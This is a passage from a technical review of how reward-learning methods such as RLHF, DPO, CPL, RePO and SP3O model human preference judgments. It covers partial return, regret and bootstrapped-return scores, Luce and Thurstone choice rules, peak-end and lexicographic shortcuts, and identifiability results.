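CPL was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main alternative, P-IQL, fitted a reward function under the partial return model and then trained a policy on it with a standard offline algorithm. CPL was also compared with imitation of the preferred clips and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that got 3.84 million extra steps of experience. With the robot's state given as numbers and few comparisons per clip, CPL did best on five of the six tasks. With images and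 few comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million.

These results can't show that people judge by regret, because a program labeled the clips by choosing the one with lower estimated regret. They show that CPL works well if the regret model is true. Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with human labels that the Preference Transformer team had collected for simulated walking and hopping robots. The scores below use the same scale as the previous section, where 100 means expert performance.

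| Dataset | P-IQL (plain sum) | Preference Transformer (weighted sum) | CPL (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

CPL won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest it lost because a single person had labeled that dataset using rules planned in advance, and those rules may not match regret. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on who does the labeling. The methods also differ in much more than their preference models. Because there were so few human answers, CPL had to train on the predictions of a separate network, which predicted which whole clip the labeler would prefer. The averages are therefore poor evidence for either view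 of how people judge.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to learn safe policies from stored data, and cites the criticism of the partial return model as one reason for this choice.

### A version for language models

Many developers fine-tune language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also adjusts the policy directly to fit people's choices. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each clip contains one action and both clips start from the same state, the user's prompt.

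Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning partly by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. They base this on psychological research into mental simulation and counterfactual thinking.

Their method, regret-based preference optimization (RePO), therefore takes into account who wrote the text. For a writer that follows policy $\mu$, the regret of a step $o$ after the text $q$ is $V^*(q) - Q^\mu(q,o)$. Knox and colleagues' formula assumes that optimal decisions will follow the step, whereas RePO's assumes that the same writer will continue. Kim, Cho and colleagues prove that the negated regret equals

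$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)} - D(\mu,\pi^*)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The logarithm is the score that DPO uses. The term $D$ measures how far the writer is likely to stray from the optimal policy in the rest of the text, and RePO estimates it from the rest of the response. If the writer's probabilities are unknown, a simpler version assumes that the writer was certain to produce exactly the text it did.

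Kim, Cho and colleagues compared RePO with DPO and several related methods on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The closest competitor was KTO, which models people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model, and the percentage of correct answers on two sets of math problems.

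| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 billion | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4 billion | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4 billion | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7 billion | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4 billion | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every row. It beat KTO on the mathematics problems with the smaller model but did worse in the other four rows. On AlpacaEval 2, another test of general helpfulness, the smaller model won 44% of comparisons after training with RePO, 39% with KTO and 26% with DPO.

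The researchers also cut the endings off correct solutions and labeled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs to the training data raised DPO's GSM8K score on the smaller model from 72.6% to 77.7%, but left RePO's almost unchanged at about 80%. Kim, Cho and colleagues conclude that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions, a preference they regard as typical of human judgment.

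RePO's scores are not evidence that people judge by regret, though it may well be a better training method than DPO. For the general tests, the researchers built a synthetic set of about 16,000 preferences between responses from language models. For mathematics, they preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones. KTO's similar scores also suggest that a method can achieve much of the improvement over DPO without using regret. To learn whether regret describes people, researchers have to check how well a regret model predicts human answers that they did not use to fit it.

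## The view that people judge where the behavior is heading

Someone who watches ten moves from the middle of a chess game may care less about the moves than about who is now likely to win. Another group of preference models builds on this idea by scoring a clip on the rewards in it plus the prospects at its end. These models differ mainly in whose estimate of those prospects they use.

### Change in expected return

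The most demanding version uses the true prospects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a segment's *change in expected return* as

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

The formula measures how much better or worse off the agent is by the end of the clip, counting what it has already collected. Like regret, it assumes that viewers know the optimal state values. The two models make different predictions only when chance plays a part, because change in expected return includes the effects of luck and regret excludes them. The table gives the share of viewers each model predicts will choose clip A in the van and lottery ticket examples from the previous section, at temperature 1.

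| Clip A | Clip B | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van goes from cell 3 to 2 to 1 | Van goes from cell 3 to 4 to 5 | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Buys a winning ticket | Doesn't buy a ticket | over 99.9% | 27% | over 99.9% |

Knox and colleagues wrote in 2022 that regret without the luck correction, which amounts to this model, seems to suit people who judge by outcomes. They couldn't test this with their human data, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used a map with randomly connected tunnels (covered below) to separate the two models.

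The start value matters when clips begin in different places. In the earlier example of two vans that drive straight to the goal from cells 1 and 3, the model predicts an even split, as regret does. Without the start value, it would predict an 88% preference for the shorter trip, as partial return does. Knox and colleagues thought people might plausibly ignore the start, so they also learned rewards from their human data using a model without that term. The regret model produced near-optimal policies at least as often as this model, no matter how they divided the data. This is only mild evidence that people take the starting point into account, because the comparison tested the learned policies rather than how well each model predicted people's answers.

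### Two people who want the same treasure

Marklund and Van Roy drop the assumption that viewers know the true prospects. Their score is the *bootstrapped return*:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ is the viewer's own estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The formula leaves out the value of the starting state. This omission makes no difference when both clips begin in the same state.

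Their treasure grid shows why the viewer's beliefs matter. For a numerical example, suppose a robot is in cell 2 of a row of seven. A treasure worth 10 points is in cell 7, and each move subtracts 1 point. In clip A, the robot moves one cell left, to cell 1. In clip B, it moves two cells right, to cell 4. One viewer thinks the left edge is a dead end, while the other thinks the row wraps around, so a robot that moves left from cell 1 reappears in cell 7.

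| Viewer's belief | Value of cell 1 | Value of cell 4 | Score of A | Score of B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| Wraps around | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 95% |

The two kinds of viewer have the same goal but tend to give opposite answers. The partial return model predicts that 73% of each kind will choose A, only because A has one fewer move.

If the row doesn't really wrap around, a learner that knows this and assumes regret will make the mistake described in the first section and infer a large reward on the left from the second viewer's vote. Its policy would be ideal if the row did wrap around, but instead the robot goes to the left edge and keeps trying to move through it.

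A learner that assumes bootstrapped return avoids this by estimating reward and value separately, without needing a map. It can distinguish them because a reward counts whenever the robot passes through a cell, while a value counts only where the clip ends. Suppose the second viewer compares a move from cell 2 to cell 1 with a move from cell 2 to cell 3. They value cell 1 at 9 and cell 3 at 7, so the model gives an 88% chance that they choose the move left. If each clip continues with a move back to cell 2, both clips have equal penalties and end values, so the model predicts an even split. A reward in cell 1 would have made the viewer favor the trip left in both comparisons. The learner can therefore infer that the viewer sees cell 1 as a good place to continue from, but not as a goal.

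This protection depends on people judging prospects. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that if viewers with a wrong map judge decisions instead, their false beliefs can end up in the learned reward even when the learner assumes bootstrapped return.

### Mistaking prospects for rewards

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes the case where people choose by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes that they add up rewards. If each comparison shows two single moves from the same state, people's answers depend only on where the moves lead. The learner's formula has no separate term for the prospects after a move, so with unlimited data linking all the states, it records each state's value as its reward, up to an added constant.

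This can be disastrous. In their example, an agent waits in a neutral state until it can enter an unpleasant state, which has a reward of −1. From there, it can move to a state with a large reward and then return to the neutral state. The unpleasant state has a high value because the large reward comes next, so an agent that receives this value as its reward will enter the unpleasant state and stay there forever. If the large reward is 20 and the agent has a 1-in-15 chance of leaving the neutral state at each step, the best policy earns an average of about 1.1 points per step. The agent that stays in the unpleasant state earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

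Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player must climb a ladder to get a key, but a program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

### The alignment theorem

The main argument for bootstrapped return is a theorem that Marklund and Van Roy derive from two axioms. The first axiom is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences between entire futures, including gambles between futures, so that the person prefers whichever has the higher expected total reward. The second is that the person imagines, perhaps wrongly, how events will continue after each clip, and prefers clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer A with its imagined continuation to B with its own.

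Marklund and Van Roy prove from these axioms that some pair of a reward function and a value function reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and that the reward function in any such pair ranks entire futures as the person does. A learner that finds such a pair has therefore found the person's goals, whatever the person believes. The proof uses clips that end in the same state to determine the rewards, up to their scale and a constant added to every step. The constant doesn't change the ranking because the theorem concerns futures that never end. In a task that ends, like the van's, the learner would also have to count the time after arrival.

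The second axiom requires the clip's effects to be temporary. In the imagined continuation, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state can't depend on where the clip ended. A robot that eventually reaches the treasure and stays there, whichever way it goes, meets this condition. The condition excludes a viewer who imagines that one clip leaves the robot broken forever while the other leaves it earning rewards. The gap between those two futures grows without limit, so no finite state value can represent it.

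The axiom also excludes people who simply add up rewards, because they act as if every state had a value of 0. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state, where the reward is 1 per step, and a bad state, where it is −1. In one clip, the agent spends a step in the good state and then arrives in the bad one, for a score of 1. The other clip shows only the starting position in the good state, for a score of 0. Someone who adds up rewards prefers the first clip. But the second leaves the agent in the good state with that reward still to collect, and the worst that can happen next is a move to the bad state, so no imagined future in these two states could justify the preference.

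Their solution is to add a fictitious state with no rewards and assume the agent goes there as soon as the clip ends. The theorem then covers people who add up rewards, and the learned reward function is still correct for the real states. But this also makes the second axiom much weaker. If fictitious moves can carry any reward, one can construct a continuation to justify any finite state values, including a very low value for a broken robot. The only remaining claim is that people add the rewards in a clip to a number that depends only on its final state, which experiments would have to test.

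### Learning from simulated people

Marklund and Van Roy also tested how much data a learner needs to separate goals from beliefs. They simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid and stay there. The reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One person knew the robot couldn't pass through walls. The other believed it could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so valued every corner highly. Both compared random walks of length 3, and their answers followed the bootstrapped return model with logistic noise.

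The learner recovered the shared reward function from either person's answers. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error to 0.1, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for 25 cells, considering that Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared at most several thousand pairs per task.

The researchers had made this test harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. When they instead made all clips end in the same cell, learning was faster because the value estimates canceled and the answers depended only on the rewards. This helped most when they multiplied one person's value estimates by as much as eight, which otherwise slowed learning considerably. Bootstrapped return and partial return make the same predictions when clips share an end state, so a designer who can arrange such pairs can use partial return, the older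 formula.

Marklund and Van Roy collected no human data. Their simulated people followed the model exactly and never changed their beliefs, but a real viewer who saw the robot bump into a wall might stop believing in the shortcut. They cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards seemed to reflect later rewards as evidence that people look ahead, but a program supplied the labels in that experiment.

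### Forecasting what this program will do

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make a more specific assumption about what viewers imagine. They assume that viewers forecast how well the program they are watching will do if it carries on as before. For a clip of $L$ steps, the score is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{L-1}\big[Q^{\pi}(s_L,a_L) + \xi\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the program's current policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\xi$ is the viewer's forecasting error, which can be biased but has a maximum size. Assmus and colleagues place their model between partial return and regret. In this model, viewers take the future into account but don't need to know the best possible behavior. For example, if a beginner reaches a winning chess position, the optimal state value is high, but the forecast depends on whether this beginner can go on to win.

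The training method, SP3O, collects many votes on each pair of clips, converts the share of votes into a difference in score by inverting the logistic formula, and adjusts the policy to favor the actions in the better clip. It does this without estimating rewards or state values. With longer clips, the forecast starts further in the future, where discounting makes errors matter less, but the same amount of viewing covers fewer clips. In a test with a simulated running robot, the best clip length increased with the amount of behavior the evaluator could view, as Assmus and colleagues had predicted.

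They also compared SP3O with three methods that use whole trajectories, on three simulated robots. In the longest tasks, SP3O did best on every robot with at least one of the three clip lengths they tried. But a program supplied the answers, with 50 votes per pair, and it used the rewards the robot later collected as its forecasts. People's forecasts would probably be much less accurate.

In a second test, SP3O trained a language model to write less toxic text. It beat an online version of DPO and performed about as well as P3O. When the training texts were longer, it learned faster than both. A toxicity classifier scored each sentence on its own, so its scores involved no forecasting. The two tests are evidence that comparing short clips is efficient, but they don't show that people forecast.

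An experiment with human participants comes closer to testing this. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a simulated self-driving car that drove well. Another group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous unless the car executed it perfectly, and the other showed more cautious driving.

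People who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

If the videos left people's rewards unchanged, neither partial return nor regret, which assumes optimal driving, predicts a difference between the groups. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the viewer imagines. When outcomes are certain, this score equals the bootstrapped return under that policy minus the viewer's estimate of the start state's value, so the two models make the same predictions for clips with the same start. The crash video could also have made people more wary of fast driving in general, which would change their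 rewards rather than their forecasts. Participants who saw it wrote less favorably about the car's abilities, which suggests that their beliefs about the car changed, but their rewards may have changed too.

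## The views on error: random noise or mental shortcuts

The models in the last three sections score behaviors differently, but nearly all use the logistic choice rule to turn the scores into an answer. That rule describes someone who misjudges at random, and more often when two clips are close in score. Other researchers think people judge by mental shortcuts, which push their mistakes in a consistent direction. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but not consistent ones. If 70% of readers choose the longer of two equally good texts, a learner that assumes random noise will estimate that the extra length adds about 0.85 points of reward, and data from more readers will only make that estimate more certain.

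### Luce's axiom and the exponential

The noisy-rational view builds on a principle that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce's choice axiom says that the relative popularity of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, write it as

$$P(a, M) = P(a, M') \sum_{a' \in M'} P(a', M)$$

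Here $M$ is a set of options, $M'$ is a smaller set taken from it, and $P(a,M)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$ from $M$. Suppose that 60% of viewers choose clip A from a set of three, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A gets two-thirds of the choices that go to either A or B, so the axiom requires viewers to choose A two-thirds of the time when A and B are the only options. People who obey the axiom act as if each option had a positive value and its probability of being chosen were its share of the set's total value. In this example, the values could be 6, 3 and 1.

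The axiom doesn't say how these values depend on reward. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, explain, one gets the usual formula by also assuming that an option's value is the exponential of its reward. This is the Luce–Shepard rule. With a general score $f$ in place of the reward, it reads

$$P(a, M) = \frac{e^{f(a)}}{\sum_{b \in M} e^{f(b)}}$$

For two options, the Luce–Shepard rule is the logistic rule at temperature 1. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a clip with a score of 2 beats a clip with a score of 1 in 73% of comparisons, while 20 beats 10 in over 99.9%. If values were equal to the scores instead of their exponentials, both figures would be 67%.

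### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

An older theory describes where the noise might come from. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people who compare the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions don't always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, and that people choose whichever one seems better at that moment. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the probability of preferring A is

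$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much the impression of each specimen varies, and $r$ is the correlation between the two. The correlation is positive if a generous mood improves both impressions, and negative if one fine specimen makes the other look worse. In the simplest version, Case V, all impressions vary equally.

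For pairs, Case V and Luce's rule are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%. Luce's rule predicts that A beats C in 88%, and Case V predicts 89%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, also discusses a threshold model that Dawkins proposed in 1969, in which a person's level of excitation varies and an option becomes acceptable when the level passes that option's threshold. If both options are acceptable, the person picks one at random. This model predicts 85%, and Yellott notes that all three models fit Dawkins's large collection of paired comparisons very well.

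Luce's rule is a special case of Thurstone's idea. Earlier researchers had shown that the rule follows exactly if the noise in each impression is independent and has a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Yellott proved that no other distribution gives Luce's rule when people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs, as long as the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option. When people choose only from pairs, other distributions also give the rule.

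Yellott also found a simpler assumption that leads to the same distribution. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered five identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Within this family of models, only double exponential noise guarantees that.

Replacing the logistic curve with a normal (Gaussian) curve would change little in preference-based learning. The assumption that all impressions vary equally has larger effects. Suppose the clips in each of two pairs differ in score by 1, and impressions of them are independent. If the first pair is easy to follow, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each clip, Thurstone's formula predicts that 92% of answers favor the better clip. If the second pair is confusing, with a standard deviation of 2 for each clip, it predicts 64%. A learner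 that uses one temperature for every pair will infer a much smaller difference in reward for the second pair.

Thurstone also wrote that when answers from many people are pooled, the assumption of normal noise is safe only if the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen. An 80% vote for one clip could come from people who are all somewhat unsure, or from a firm majority and a firm minority who want different things.

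### The least committal assumption

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula without a theory of impressions. Suppose we know only how much reward a person loses, on average, by not always choosing the best option. Many patterns of choice have the same average loss. The table shows three patterns for options worth 2, 1 and 0 points, each with an average loss of half a point.

| Pattern | Chooses 2 points | Chooses 1 point | Chooses 0 points |
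|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks the worst | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Never picks the middle | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Maximum entropy | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. The pattern with the most entropy adds the least information beyond the known average, and by a standard theorem its probabilities are proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$. This is Boltzmann choice, and $\beta$ is smaller when the average loss is larger.

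The argument adds nothing for a single pair, because the average loss already determines the error rate. Someone who loses an average of 0.24 points when the options differ by 2 must be choosing the worse one 12% of the time. To get one temperature for many pairs, the average loss must be fixed over all the pairs together. If the person instead lost an average of 0.24 points on each pair, they would choose the worse option 6% of the time when the options differ by 4 points, while a constant temperature of 1 predicts 2%.

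Jeon and colleagues present their derivation as a model of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best. But satisficing can also describe a mental shortcut. A viewer who accepts any clip above some standard might choose at random between two acceptable clips, even if one is much better than the other. The derivation includes only the average quality of the choices, not how the person makes them.

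The maximum-entropy argument is a good one for using Boltzmann choice as a default when nothing else is known. Once researchers know that readers favor long texts, the model with the fewest added assumptions has to include that preference too. Adding the average length of the chosen texts as a second known quantity puts a bonus for length in the formula's exponent.

### Judging by a few moments or one feature

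Adding up every moment of an experience is arguably the rational way to judge it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call summation over time an "appealingly simple model" and point out that it satisfies the basic requirement that extra pain should make an experience worse and extra pleasure should make it better. The partial return model applies this kind of sum to clips.

People's judgments of past experiences can violate the requirement. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had participants hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, participants did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. Most participants chose to repeat the longer trial.

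The usual explanation is the *peak–end rule*, under which people judge an episode by its most intense moment and its last one. As a rough illustration of the experiment, suppose that each 10-second period at 14 °C causes 8 points of discomfort, and the three extra periods cause 7, 6 and 5. In this version of the rule, the episode's overall score is the average of the scores for its worst and last periods.

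| Trial | Sum of all periods | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −48 | −8 |
| Long | −66 | −6.5 |

At temperature 1, a model that sums the periods predicts that almost nobody will choose the long trial, while the peak–end rule predicts that 82% will. Adding random noise to the summing model cannot raise its prediction to 82%, because noise moves predictions toward 50% but never past it.

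Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled earlier studies and found that the peak–end effect is large, robust and stronger than the effect of duration. But remembering one's own pain differs from comparing two robots seen a few seconds ago. A viewer can probably remember most of a two-second clip, so the effect seems more likely to matter for long clips.

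The peak–end rule is also easy to confuse with the view that people judge where the behavior is heading, since both give special importance to the end of a clip. A clip that ends with a car overtaking a rival just before a bend it can't take would separate them. A viewer who follows the peak–end rule would rate the clip higher for the overtaking, while a viewer who thinks ahead would rate it lower for the coming crash.

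Another kind of shortcut relies on one feature at a time. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that such simple rules often lead to good decisions. One such rule is the *lexicographic semiorder*, which Amos Tversky described in 1969. A person using it compares the most important feature first and moves on to the next only if the options are nearly equal on the first. For example, a viewer might prefer whichever van has gained at least two more cells than the other, and otherwise choose the van with fewer scrapes.

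| Clip | Cells gained | Scrapes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

This viewer prefers B to A and C to B, because the vans in each pair are only one cell apart and the preferred one has fewer scrapes. But they prefer A to C, because A is two cells ahead. The preferences form a circle, although the viewer has made no random mistakes. No set of fixed scores can reproduce these preferences, since A would have to score below B, B below C, and C below A.

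In *Establishing the Laws of Preferential Choice Behavior*, Bhatia, Loomes and Read (2021) list eleven models, including this one, that give disproportionate importance to the largest differences between options. Because so many researchers arrived at this idea independently, Bhatia and colleagues think it may capture a general property of choice. In such models, a feature's importance can depend on the other option, so a clip's score may change between comparisons.

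When people compare texts, they may take shortcuts such as choosing the longer or more confident answer, because they can see length and tone at a glance, while checking facts takes effort. A reader who relies on a shortcut may choose very consistently, so consistent choices don't prove careful judgment.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

The noise and shortcut views both allow for a settled preference that people express imperfectly. Some psychologists doubt that people always have one. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described *preference reversals*, in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher on a numerical scale (reviewed in Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time.

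Wording can change which considerations affect people's answers. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although both describe the same facts. At the extreme, people have no opinion but answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Political scientists call these answers *non-attitudes*. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated over time.

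A defender of the noisy-rational view can accept much of this. If different considerations come to mind on different occasions and a person chooses A 75% of the time, the defender can call that a weak preference for A and fit a score to it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable, but they object that the formula treats two other cases the same way. In one, called a non-attitude, the person has no preference to measure. In the other, choices vary with the wording or the order of presentation, and a learner should not treat that variation as part of what the person wants.

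Experimenters can control some of these effects. If viewers tend to pick the clip on the left, randomly assigning clips to sides keeps this habit from favoring any particular clip, though the habit still makes the answers noisier. Randomization can't remove a bias toward long texts, because a text's length is the same on either side.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and less stable when people judge abstract or value-laden qualities such as political neutrality or harmfulness. By that reasoning, a viewer comparing a robot that walks with one that falls over probably has a real preference.

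### Why a test of the score is not a test of the choice rule

What people judge is a separate question from how they make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of their model that keeps the exponential formula but applies it to the value of an action, $Q^*$, instead of the reward of a whole trajectory. Bhatia and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of more than 150 models of choice. They left out Luce's and Thurstone's models because those describe only how noise affects a choice and could apply to any account of value.

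People can also use shortcuts whatever they are judging. Suppose clip A contains two mistakes with a regret of 2 each, and clip B contains one mistake with a regret of 3. A viewer who adds up the regret, with logistic noise at temperature 1, has a 73% chance of preferring B. A viewer with the same noise who remembers only the worst mistake in each clip has a 73% chance of preferring A. Both are judging the quality of decisions, but a researcher who tests only the summed version of regret would count the second viewer's choices as evidence against the regret model.

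The opposite error is possible too. If the clips with less regret also tend to have better endings, the choices of viewers who follow the peak–end rule will seem to support the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked their results under both noiseless and logistic choice, which protects against assuming the wrong amount of noise but can't rule out a shortcut that happens to agree with one of the scores.

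### What each view predicts

The clearest difficulty for Luce's rule comes from similar options. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) discusses an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A traveler chooses between a yellow bus, a red bus and a train, and is equally likely to choose either option in any pair, so Luce's rule gives each option a one-third chance when all three are available. But a traveler who doesn't care about color will probably treat the buses as one option, taking the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

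Bobu and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for robots, whose possible paths form a continuum of near-copies. If a robot has two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, Boltzmann choice gives the left path a 50% chance. Adding two near-copies of the right path lowers this to 25%.

This is evidence against Luce's rule but not against noise in general. Gul and colleagues propose an *attribute rule*, in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as being a bus, and then an option that has it. They prove that every such rule is equivalent to giving each option a noisy score and choosing the highest. For example, if the impressions of the two buses always rise and fall together, as Thurstone's correlation allows, adding the second bus doesn't lower the train's chance of being chosen.

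Cycles of preference are a separate test. Under Luce's rule, a person can sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but Alós-Ferrer and Mihm explain that the opposite cycle must be equally likely. In the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C in 73% of comparisons and A beats C in 88%, each cycle has about a 6% chance. But if the viewer who compared vans by cells and scrapes presses the wrong button 10% of the time, one cycle occurs 73% of the time and the other 0.1%.

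Researchers have to look for circular preferences within one person's answers. If three equally large groups rank the clips A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of the votes favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, although no individual's preferences are circular.

The table compares the usual noisy-rational model (the Luce–Shepard rule with one temperature) with the other two views, mental shortcuts and constructed preferences. Those two are broad families of models, so their columns list effects they can explain, though not every version predicts every effect.

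| What researchers vary or measure | Luce–Shepard rule | Shortcuts | Constructed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option similar to an existing one | Takes choices from all the others in proportion to their shares | Can take choices mainly from the option it resembles | Can change which considerations come to mind |
| Cycles of preference | Equally likely in both directions | One direction can dominate | One direction can dominate if different pairs bring up different considerations |
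| Errors as the scores get closer | Rise smoothly toward 50% | Depend on the feature or moment the person uses, and can exceed 50% | Hard to define without a settled preference |
| Order and wording | No effect if the scores stay the same | Matter if they change what stands out | Often matter |

Paired comparisons can test for cycles only if the pairs form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If no clip appears in more than one pair, the choice rule alone can fit any percentages. Testing the effects of adding an option requires people to choose from three or more options at once. Luce's axiom imposes no restriction when people choose only within pairs.

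## What comparisons alone can reveal about the model behind them

A researcher who already knows how people compare clips can ask whether enough of their answers would determine the reward. Regret has the stronger theoretical results on this question, but those results assume that people judge by regret. They therefore can't settle whether the answers alone would show which preference model people follow.

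### Recovering the reward when the model is known

Knox and colleagues define an *identifiable* preference model using a hypothetical dataset that contains every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, with preferences generated by that model. The learner is given the preference model but not the reward function or the discount factor, and it may return any combination of the two that minimizes the cross-entropy loss. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and every segment length, all such combinations have the same optimal policies as the true one, even if their rewards differ.

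Their proof that regret passes this test assumes unlimited data. A reward function that minimizes the loss must then give the true probability for every pair, so it ranks all segments by regret in the true order. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only for segments made up entirely of optimal actions, so those segments rank highest. Because the dataset contains every segment, the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state, and those actions determine the optimal policies.

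The proof requires only that viewers choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal, so it doesn't rely on the logistic curve. Viewers who never choose wrongly meet this requirement, and so do viewers whose answers are very noisy. Viewers who take shortcuts, such as remembering only the worst mistake in each segment, may not.

### A gamble that perfect answers can't evaluate

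Partial return fails the test in several situations. Knox and colleagues illustrate one with a choice between a safe action, which scores 0 points, and a gamble, which has even odds of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The episode ends after either action. If the prize is 11 points, the gamble averages 0.5 points and is the better action. If the prize is 9 points, the gamble averages −0.5, and the safe action is better.

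| Prize | Clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Plays safe | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 11 | Gambles and wins | 11 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 11 | Gambles and loses | −10 | 0 | −10.5 |
| 9 | Plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Gambles and wins | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 9 | Gambles and loses | −10 | 0.5 | −10 |

With a prize of 11, only the regret model ranks the losing gamble above the safe action. At temperature 1, it predicts that 62% of viewers will prefer the clip of the losing gamble, while the other two models predict that almost nobody will.

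If viewers judge by partial return and never make mistakes, they rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Their answers stay the same although the best action changes, so the learner can't work out whether to gamble, however much data it has. Answers based on change in expected return have the same problem, but regret-based answers reverse when the prize drops below 10.

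Random mistakes can help here, because under the logistic rule the error rate shows how far apart two scores are. In practice, though, the errors may be too rare to use. About 1 viewer in 60,000 would choose the safe clip over the winning one if the prize were 11, and about 1 in 8,100 would if it were 9. A learner would need tens of thousands of answers to tell these rates apart, and a few people pressing the wrong button would hide the difference.

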